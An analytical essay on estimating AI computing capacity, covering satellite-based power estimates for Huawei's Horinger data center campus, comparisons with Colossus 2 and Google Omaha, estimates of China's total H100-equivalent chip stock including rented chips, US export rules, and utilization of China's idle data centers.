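The next step is to identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, have fewer, much larger fans. Confusing the two can make an estimate badly wrong. When Epoch treated the equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers.

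Analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans. Epoch has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then convert that heat into a number of chips:

IT power = heat each unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and the network)

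The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to cover the other processors, memory and networking. Epoch then converts the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) in the usual way.

Epoch's examples include a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using its model, Epoch estimates that the seven towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat in total, or about 30 MW each. Suppose a Chinese building has two towers like these, a cooling overhead of 1.2, and Huawei 910C chips that draw 800 watts each. The overhead and wattage are round numbers for illustration.

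- The towers can remove about 60 MW of heat, so the building has 50 MW of IT power.
- Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) once its share of the other equipment is included, so 50 MW is enough for about 36,000 chips.
- A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, which gives about 27,000 H100e.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. One was the Omaha building, where a permit gives the flow of cooling water. In other cases the predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips. Epoch had already adjusted the model to fit these reference figures, so they are a weak test of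 how accurately it predicts capacity at a new site.

A separate analysis by Epoch suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means 120 to 240 MW. If the campus uses the chips Epoch assumes, it would have between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e, or about 5 to 10% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The Omaha example also shows that a good estimate of cooling doesn't guarantee a good estimate of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives each building only 79 MW of IT power, though the towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat. Some of the towers may be spares, or they may be sized for the hottest days of the year. An analyst with only the photograph would probably have estimated more than twice Epoch's figure for the building.

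### The evidence for each building

Huawei's campus has three zones. Workers began clearing land for all of them in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and satellite images show that they demolished villages. Epoch's estimate covers only the West and South zones, because the North Zone lacks the heavy cooling that AI chips usually need. If Huawei has put some AI chips in the North Zone at low density, the estimate misses them.

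| Building | Date operational | Main evidence | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 11, 2025 | finished structure, blurred fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 12, 2026 | finished structure, blurred fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 18, 2026 | finished structure, blurred fans | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 22, 2026 (forecast) | local government notice | 46 MW | 23,000 |
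| 6 (South) | February 17, 2028 (forecast) | time taken by earlier buildings | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The blurred fans are the best evidence that a building is running. Many satellites record each color a split second apart, so a spinning blade moves between colors and leaves a colored smear. A smear shows that the fan was turning, but a fan may also turn during a test or when only some of the racks behind it are full.

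In cold weather, water vapor above a cooling tower is a useful sign that it is running, but in summer a working tower may produce no visible vapor. On March 5, 2026, there was vapor above some of Building 1's towers, so they were probably still operating. Building 4 had towers by then but no vapor, and a crane stood over it, so Epoch concluded that it was not yet fully operational. This is reasonably convincing because vapor was visible at Building 1 on the same date.

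By May 12, Building 4's fans were blurred and there were cars parked in front. The cars add little, since construction workers park too.

The start dates are approximate. Building 4 could have started operating at any time between the pictures of March 5 and May 12. For Building 2, Epoch relied on a local government announcement that the "completion acceptance filing" was done around September 23, then added three months for Huawei to install the servers, about as long as Building 1 took. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but wasn't judged operational until 15 months later. If Huawei is waiting for chips, Building 2 could also be late.

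Epoch then assumes that 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate taken from a report on the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. Huawei's newest buildings could easily be fuller or emptier than that. The campus would have about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full and 53,000 if half were. Occupied racks may also be idle, which at many Chinese data centers is a bigger problem than empty racks.

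Epoch appears to have multiplied the power figure by the same 76%. Cottier and Bye estimate the site's potential IT power at 286 MW for four buildings, including Building 2. Epoch's log gives only 216 MW for the same four buildings, or 76% of that. The three buildings now running could therefore probably supply about 225 MW, of which 170 MW goes to occupied racks.

### Substations, generators and permits

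A substation's transformers limit how much electricity a site can take from the grid, and backup generators are often sized to match its peak demand. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch used both to check its estimate of 286 MW for the four buildings at Horinger. The substation gave a figure of 304 MW, which is 6% higher, and the generators gave 230 MW, which is 20% lower.

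The results agree fairly well, though neither check is precise. A substation may have spare capacity for later buildings, and companies sometimes install far less backup power than the site needs at its peak, which Epoch finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. Chinese substations are also harder to examine than American ones, because many are inside buildings and only the cables are visible. FAS found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates too, possibly because of the heat.

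In the United States, analysts can often check satellite images against permits. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and local governments often post the applications online. The applications can include the number and size of the generators, blueprints, and plans for later buildings. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources for the total power of each building, including cooling and other overheads. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

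Epoch lists no permits or other regulatory filings among its evidence for Horinger. The nearest equivalents are the completion notice for Building 2 and a report that Building 6 can hold 100,000 AI chips. According to another, unconfirmed report, the campus could have up to 50 buildings. Without permits, analysts can learn little about plans for the campus beyond the buildings already under construction.

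Epoch's page also gives an estimated cost of $6.4 billion for the site. This estimate can't be used to check the other figures, because Epoch calculates it by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, a standard rate it uses regardless of a data center's location.

### A Soviet uranium plant's power supply

In the 1950s, the CIA used electricity consumption to estimate how much uranium-235, the type used in bombs, the Soviets were making at a hidden plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Ural Mountains. The plant's output was directly proportional to the electricity it used, but the Soviets kept information about the region's power supply secret and censored every article on it.

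*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how Charles Reeves, Lowenhaupt's colleague at the CIA, worked it out. In August 1958 Reeves noticed a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet magazine, of the control room for the Urals power grid. A board on its wall showed the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, but Reeves had controlled Boston's electricity supply from a similar room.

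He recognized one hydroelectric station because its transmission lines connected as they did in a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. From there, he traced lines that the Soviets had described in print to other stations. The board showed eight generator symbols for one of these stations and five for another, the same numbers of generators that a British delegation had counted on a visit in 1957.

The lines to Verkh Neyvinsk ran off the edge of the picture. Reeves found a Soviet book that listed a 102-mile line "to Sverdlovsk", the regional capital. He measured that distance along the railroad from the power station where the line began and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk instead. Photographs from spy balloons showed the paths cut through the forest for other lines. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four from visiting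 delegations and about 25 local photographs.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. That was about half as much as the American uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used. Three months later a U-2 photographed the site, and analysts concluded from the pictures that his estimate was about 10% too high. They had to infer the power from the substations and power lines they could see, so their figure was also an estimate. Lowenhaupt writes that intelligence analysts rarely get such confirmation.

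*Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA account, describes the hope that photographs of such a plant would show its use of electricity and cooling water. Analysts now look for similar things at data centers. But the CIA could estimate uranium output from power use because it roughly knew the rate between them, and there is no such rate for AI chips.

### The same power, different computing capacity

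How much computing a megawatt supports depends on the chips, which satellites can't photograph. The table uses Epoch's estimates for four sites. The power figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and its H100e figure follows from the 7% comparison with Horinger.

| Site | IT power | H100e | kW per H100e | Chips assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
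| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 | Ascend 910C and 910B |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 | Ascend 910C |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 | four types of Google TPU |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | about 1.2 million | 0.8 | mostly newer Nvidia chips |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. Comparing the two sites by power alone would overstate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, which fits this difference.

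The effect is even clearer at Omaha, where Epoch assigns 79 MW to each of the five current and planned buildings. Epoch infers each building's chips from when it opens and which chips Google owned about three months earlier.

| Google building | Opening | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.7 |
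| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 304,000 | 0.3 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 401,000 | 0.2 |

On these assumptions, the last building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power. Horinger in 2026 is about as efficient as the building Google opened in April 2024. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with newer ones, that building's capacity could increase severalfold without any change visible from outside.

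Newer chips don't always provide more computing capacity per kilowatt. Epoch expects Building 6 at Horinger to hold Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has about half the peak speed of an H100. The building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. By early 2028 the campus's power would roughly double, while its computing capacity would grow by 74%.

The assumption about which chips Horinger uses is fairly safe, because Huawei owns the site and makes its own chips. Cottier and Bye also note that company documents describe "hypernode" servers built for large AI models. Xataka reports Epoch's breakdown as about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Those 910Cs would be roughly a sixth of all that Epoch thinks Huawei had made by the end of 2025, which is plausible for its flagship data center.

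The assumption that the chips are Huawei 910Cs is much less safe at the other Chinese site in the table. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the probable owner and user of the chips, but marks both guesses as speculative. Reaching 123,000 H100e would require about 162,000 910Cs, all installed by December 2025. That would be more than a quarter of the 910Cs Epoch estimates Huawei had made by then, and over half of the 300,000 that Bloomberg's sources expected for 2025. ByteDance also buys Nvidia chips. If the site holds Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, its 221 MW would support about 270,000 H100e.

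According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts would struggle to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. FAS replied that the images are good enough to check construction claims and make broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's results on power support FAS, since a typical error of less than 1.4 is useful. Heim and Pilz still seem right about the type of chip, which Epoch has to infer from other evidence.

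### Sites that surveys miss

Epoch AI launched its survey in November 2025 with 13 American data centers, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 the survey covered 86 sites with 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch raised this share to 46% on December 3, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total comes from Epoch's estimates of chip sales, which also have errors.

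Only three of the 86 sites were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch's data. Globaia attributes this to the difficulty of verifying Chinese sites from public sources. Analysts therefore can't estimate China's total by adding up the sites in the survey, but they can use Horinger to check part of a total they reached another way.

The largest gap in Epoch's coverage is small sites. Epoch generally includes a data center only if it will reach about 100 MW when finished, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. Twenty sites of 50 MW each would together have more power than Colossus 2, and most people would probably never hear of them. FAS notes that smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings in cities, with none of the usual equipment visible around them.

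Some large data centers are also hard to measure because of their design. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover it. Envision, a Chinese energy company, is building an 800 MW campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where all the servers share one water loop with no central chiller plant. SemiAnalysis sent researchers there in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The heat still has to leave the building, but a model based on standard chillers and cooling towers may misjudge how much.

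None of these companies was trying to hide. The Soviet Union, by contrast, built its secret nuclear cities in dense forest and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in a CIA journal. The trees gave some protection from spies on the ground but much less from cameras overhead, and Corona satellites eventually photographed most of the country. A government that wanted to hide AI chips today would probably do better to spread them among many ordinary buildings. That would make it harder to train one large model, but the chips could still run finished models for users.

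## China's total stock of AI computing power: two estimates and an official figure

In early 2026 Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e of computing power, according to two articles that ChinaTalk published on consecutive days that spring. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, while Nick Corvino estimated how much computing China's AI models need and arrived at almost the same number. The Chinese government's figure for the end of 2025 works out to about 1.6 million H100e. Much of the difference comes from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up about a million of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the chips Google has designed for itself come to almost 4 million H100e.

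### Adding up the chips

Zakaria's estimate has four parts.

| Source of chips | H100e | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia and AMD revenue |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | court cases, news reports, a simulation |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | company reports, estimates of Huawei's output |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | news reports, tender documents, a simulation |
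| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The legal sales are the best documented, because Nvidia's revenue from the chips it designed for China gave Epoch AI a good basis for counting them. Sales of the older A100 are harder to count because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, and they cause most of the uncertainty in this row.

ChinaTalk is also fairly confident about Chinese-made chips, because the numbers can come directly from company reports. That may be true of some smaller designers, but Huawei accounts for 78% of this row, and estimates of its output are much less certain. The next largest supplier, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100e because each is much weaker than an H100. The count for a few of the smallest companies stops in mid-2025.

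The rental figure is the largest and the least certain. Zakaria gave the simulation a range for each foreign data center that Chinese companies are known or thought to use. The biggest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle, the American cloud company, runs for ByteDance. He then multiplied the result to allow for unreported rentals. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

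ChinaTalk seems to have calculated the range for the total by adding up the four low figures, which gives 1.75 million, and the four high ones, which gives 4.8 million. The true total would be that low or that high only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a 90% interval would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Before conversion to H100e, the first three rows total about 4.8 million chips. CSIS counts a similar 4.6 million for China, although the two counts differ widely for the A800 and H800. The average chip in ChinaTalk's count has only 38% of an H100's arithmetic speed.

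### Working back from demand

Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and asked how many chips it would take. His calculation has four steps:

- Running finished models for users keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
- Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and companies keep some capacity for peaks. So this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
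- Training needs another 128,000 H100e, which brings the total to about 558,000.
- Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The largest item in the first step is business use, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino took OpenAI's published figures on its heaviest business customers, added guesses for other American companies, and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American total. He allotted 30,000 H100e to recommendation systems on shopping and video apps and 45,000, the number he trusts least, to surveillance, military and industrial systems.

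For training, he began with the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for one model and raised this by half, because he thinks Chinese laboratories understate their usage. He then estimated how many training runs other laboratories do. His total was 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 70 times his adjusted figure for the DeepSeek model. He assumed training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization.

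The estimate depends most on the assumed share of China's chips in use. If the share is 30%, the total falls to 1.9 million, and if it is 10%, the total rises to 5.6 million. Corvino took this range from conversations and commonly proposed figures.

### How much the agreement proves

Both authors say they worked separately and compared numbers only after finishing. The match is still weak evidence. In ChinaTalk's second article, Corvino calls his method "less precise" than counting chips and admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

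A match this close would be a coincidence even if both methods were unbiased. Also assuming that both published ranges are 90% intervals, the two estimates would come within 5% of each other only about 9% of the time.

The demand-side calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 he divides by it already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. The number in use at a given moment would be the 237,000 that serve users plus an average of 34,000 for training, or 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million chips, and his range of 10 to 30% gives 0.9 to 2.7 million. His calculation would work if the 20% instead meant the share of chips assigned to some job, whether or not they are busy.

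The two estimates don't cover the same chips either. Corvino scales up by the share of purchased chips in use, but some of the work he counts runs on rented chips, and companies that rent by the hour probably leave far fewer chips idle.

Official figures on token use provide another check. Corvino assumed that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. Liu (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, reports an official survey that put China's token use in 2025 at about 21,100 trillion. At Corvino's rate, that would have required 3 million H100e running all year, about 13 times his figure for all use of finished models. According to the Fujian government (2026), the country was using 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, which would require 7.3 million H100e at the same rate.

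China almost certainly doesn't have that many chips, so the rate must be much too low for most of these tokens. The official count probably includes text that users feed into models, which takes less computing per token than text the models write. Corvino used a rate about 16 times higher for casual users. He calculated that 300 million people using 1,000 tokens a day each would need only 1,000 H100e, rather than the nearly 16,000 they would need at the business rate. If the higher rate is right for everyone, the official token count roughly fits his total of 237,000 H100e, but his estimate for businesses falls from 50,000 to about 3,000.

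Zakaria's sum is therefore the better guide, and the demand-side estimate adds little to it. Corvino could have supported a Chinese total anywhere from 1 million to 5 million by using a different but equally defensible utilization rate.

### Whether rented chips count

Without rentals, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's work implies a similar total of about 2 million, since it describes its smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e as roughly a third of China's total computing power. The two estimates share much of their data, so they are not fully independent.

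King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set upper and lower limits on the amount China rents. About 20 million H100e of AI chips were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted chips that went to China, to companies that don't rent out computing power, and to the leading American laboratories. That left about 9 million H100e that anyone could rent, which is the upper limit. The lower limit is about 670,000 H100e, the total of the rentals to Chinese companies that journalists have reported.

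The upper figure is a theoretical maximum that could be reached only if every other cloud customer in the world were Chinese. King thinks the real number is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. But that total includes only the deals journalists have found, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. Zakaria's figure of 1,026,000 includes a guess at undiscovered rentals.

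| What counts as China's | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | 1.4 million |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million |
| The same, plus the rentals that King found in press reports | 2.5 million |
| The same, with ChinaTalk's rental estimate instead | 2.8 million |
| The same, with everything King found available to rent | 10.8 million |

There is a good case for counting rented chips, because Chinese companies use them for important work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. Many Chinese companies renting in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. Renting also gives Chinese companies access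 to newer chips than they can legally buy.

Zakaria is more doubtful about how useful these chips are. He argues that Chinese companies probably can't train large models on them because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong, because the delays that slow training are mostly between chips in the same data center, and an engineer in Beijing can manage a training run in Malaysia. One of his readers made the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

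Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS smuggling paper, leaves rented chips out of his forecasts because the Chinese companies don't own them. Ownership matters because the United States can cut off a rental. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, a practice that had been legal until then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

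Whether to include rented chips in the total depends on what the total is for. They belong in an estimate of how good a model a Chinese laboratory could have trained in early 2026, but not in an estimate of what China would have left after a complete break with the United States. In either case, a comparison of the two countries should not count the same rented chip for both.

The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could take $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data center revenue in the following year, The Vanguard USA reports. Epoch's prices for the servers in the Supermicro case work out to about $17,600 per H100e. At that price, the lost sales would be 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of everything Chinese companies were renting. The forecast suggests that rentals were about to grow a lot, but it doesn't measure Chinese demand, because some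 of the data centers buying those chips would also have served other customers.

The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese companies' published models, suggesting that the companies trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those chips could have been smuggled into China or rented legally in Malaysia, so this evidence can't show how much computing power China rents.

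### The official Chinese figure

China had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, the government's data policy agency (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. An H100 can do about 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

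The agency's April 2026 survey gave the same total, but press accounts of it did not specify which kind of arithmetic it used. The full annual report, published on June 8, specifies 16-bit, according to Xinhua, the state news agency, so the higher answer of 1.6 million is the right one. That figure can be compared directly with H100e, because for most of these chips the 8-bit peak is about twice the 16-bit peak.

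The official figure of 1.6 million falls between ChinaTalk's totals with and without smuggled chips. It presumably leaves out chips abroad, and officials have not said whether it includes smuggled ones.

The agreement is less reassuring because the official series is inconsistent. In June 2025 the total was 788,000 petaflops, also in 16-bit arithmetic, and IDC expected it to reach 1,037,000 by the end of the year, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). Instead it doubled in six months. The increase is equivalent to about 810,000 H100s, or 90% of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI chips Chinese companies have ever made. The United States had stopped sales of the H20 that April, so few legal imports could have contributed. Some of the growth may come from chips that arrived earlier and went into service late, but officials probably also began counting data centers they had previously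 left out.

The unit has also changed. A year earlier, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gave a headline figure of 280,000 petaflops, which was in 32-bit arithmetic and covered computing power in general. Comparing the two headline figures directly would therefore suggest a nearly sixfold increase that did not happen.

The government can't observe all of this capacity directly. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reports that the state's trial platform for managing computing power could monitor 857,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 and assign work to 96,000 of them. If all of this is AI capacity, the platform could monitor 54% of the official total and assign work to 6%. Figures for the unmonitored capacity presumably come from companies and local governments, which may have reasons to exaggerate.

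### The H200 forecast and what arrived

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of it to come from legal imports of the H200 and about 25% from Huawei. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends made abroad for Huawei through intermediaries. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, as a B200 does, his forecast comes to about 800,000 H100e, including about 480,000 H200s.

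By January Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The American rule capped exports at half the number of chips shipped to customers in the United States, a limit the institute estimated at 787,000 to 1 million. Nvidia made another 250,000 by early March, then paused production because Beijing had not approved the imports.

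The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American licenses apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Those chips don't fit the usual categories, because Chinese companies own them but they are outside the country.

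In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

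At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were reportedly offered, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, less than a fifth of the number implied by Grunewald's forecast. That is close to the 100,000 implied by reports of 10,000 chips for each of the ten buyers Washington had approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to explain, because they would cost about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

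Epoch expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s in 2026. If China received 89,000 H200s, they would make up about 9% of the combined total, and less if smuggled chips and those from other Chinese designers were included. If Beijing let in all the chips in Hong Kong before the end of the year, the H200's share of the combined Huawei and H200 total would rise to about 44%, still well short of 60%. In August, TrendForce had already forecast in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) that Chinese designers would take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market that year. If the August date for the first H200s is right, most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted as shipped to China in the first half of 2026 must have been other models.

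Grunewald's forecast of H200 imports was wrong for much the same reason as the American bomber forecasts. The chips existed, and Washington had agreed to sell them, but Beijing held back most of the imports. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China over whether relying on the H200 would leave the country's AI industry dependent on a supply that the United States could cut off. Nvidia's halt to shipments in November strengthened the argument of those worried about that dependence.

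By contrast, he underestimated Huawei. A quarter of his total is about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what Epoch now expects. Like SemiAnalysis, he expected a memory shortage to hold Huawei back more than it did. The two errors roughly cancel, so the forecast looks good to an analyst who checks only the total. Huawei's expected output and the H200s delivered come to about 960,000 H100e, well inside his interval.

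### What customer-identity rules would reveal

ChinaTalk calls for "know your customer" rules that would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. The Biden administration proposed such a regulation in January 2024. ChinaTalk also calls for the government to find a way to make Nvidia disclose who uses its chips in Southeast Asian data centers owned by companies based outside the United States.

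If cloud companies had to report each customer's identity, parent company and chip-hours, the government could replace Zakaria's rental estimate, the weakest of his four numbers, with a measurement. That would narrow his range for the total by about 40%, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from smuggling. Chip-hours would also show how heavily Chinese customers use the chips they rent, which a chip count doesn't show.

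Such rules would work less well against a customer that wants to hide its identity. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore or buy time from a reseller, and a cloud company that checks only the name on the contract would report a Singaporean customer. Sophgo's order at TSMC shows that even a supplier with strong reasons to be careful can misjudge who is behind a purchase. Reports of chip-hours also would not show what the customer used the chips for, and would not cover data centers inside China.

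The November rule makes these checks more urgent, because a foreign data center can comply only if it knows which of its customers are Chinese. It also gives those customers a new reason to hide who they are. If reported Chinese rentals fall sharply in 2027, some of the customers who seem to have left may still be renting under other names.

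## China's idle data centers: installed chips and chips in use

In 2025 journalists reported that many of China's new AI data centers were largely unused, although leading Chinese AI companies could not buy enough chips. Both problems remained in November 2026. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," said Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai data center executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

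A total of installed chips does not show how much of this capacity anyone uses. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100e and uses 25% of the hours they could run:

100,000 H100e × 8,760 hours × 0.25 = 219 million H100e-hours a year

If 100,000 H100e run an average of six hours a day, they supply as many hours of computing as 25,000 in constant use. An analyst who starts from installed chips therefore has to correct downward to estimate use, whereas in 1955 American analysts doubled a count of flying bombers to allow for grounded ones. The total is the same whether every chip runs six hours a day or 25,000 run all day while 75,000 have no customer, but only the second case leaves chips free for a new project.

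### What the utilization figures measure

Zheng distinguishes three rates: the share of rack space that is filled, the share of chips allocated to customers, and the share of chips steadily doing productive work. Empty racks contain no chips, so a low first rate means unused space rather than idle chips. The first rate matters to an analyst who works from a building's power supply, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, but not to one who counts chips from sales.

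It is unclear which rate the best-known figures from 2025 measure. In March, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused, which could include empty racks. In a July report carried by Malay Mail (2025), Reuters put utilization at 20 to 30%, citing four sources. An older figure of under 5%, in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), is for ordinary processors (CPUs) in privately held servers, so it isn't evidence about AI chips.

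The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, found that customers used 36.8% of the chip-hours that China's AI data centers made available in 2025 (1.4 billion of about 3.8 billion), according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, takes this to mean that over 60% of the country's AI computing power is idle.

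That conclusion is probably too strong. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, but ChinaTalk counted about 4.8 million chips that China had bought, smuggled or made by early 2026. Some of those arrived late in 2025 or had worn out, but CAICT seems to have covered only a small part of the total. If CAICT left out the chips that large technology companies use themselves, the national rate could be much higher than 36.8%.

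In 2026, Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, gave a lower figure for average utilization at Chinese AI data centers, under 30%. According to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), he multiplied 0.5, for how fully the chips are loaded, by 0.6, for how fast they run. The article concludes that 70% of the computing power sits idle, but by Zhang's numbers only about half does, and the rest of the loss comes from chips running slowly. Multiplying his 30% by a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) would count the loss from slow chips twice.

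The choice between 30% and 50% can change an estimate of the whole stock. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate would fall from 2.8 million H100e to 1.1 million if it used Zhang's 50% instead of the 20% it assumed. But Zhang's factor covers only chips in data centers, while ChinaTalk's also covers chips in transit or being installed.

### Why customers did not use them

Local officials had reasons to build data centers whether or not anyone needed them. Huxiu reports that their superiors judge them on investment, racks and petaflops, while the companies that use the chips care about the hourly cost of using them. Dong'e county in Shandong province planned a 1.5 billion yuan (about $200 million) center. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in such centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Investors expected government bodies and state-owned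 firms to become customers.

A second explanation is that developers built for training just as demand moved to inference. Training needs large clusters, while inference can run on small groups of chips near users. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) describes this shift as still to come, with training now taking over 70% of computing power and inference taking over 70% in future. But its footnote cites an IDC forecast that inference would already take 72.6% in China in 2025, and Guo puts training at only 25%. The shift therefore seems to have largely happened. It does not fully explain why so many chips are idle, because most chips that can train a model can also run one.

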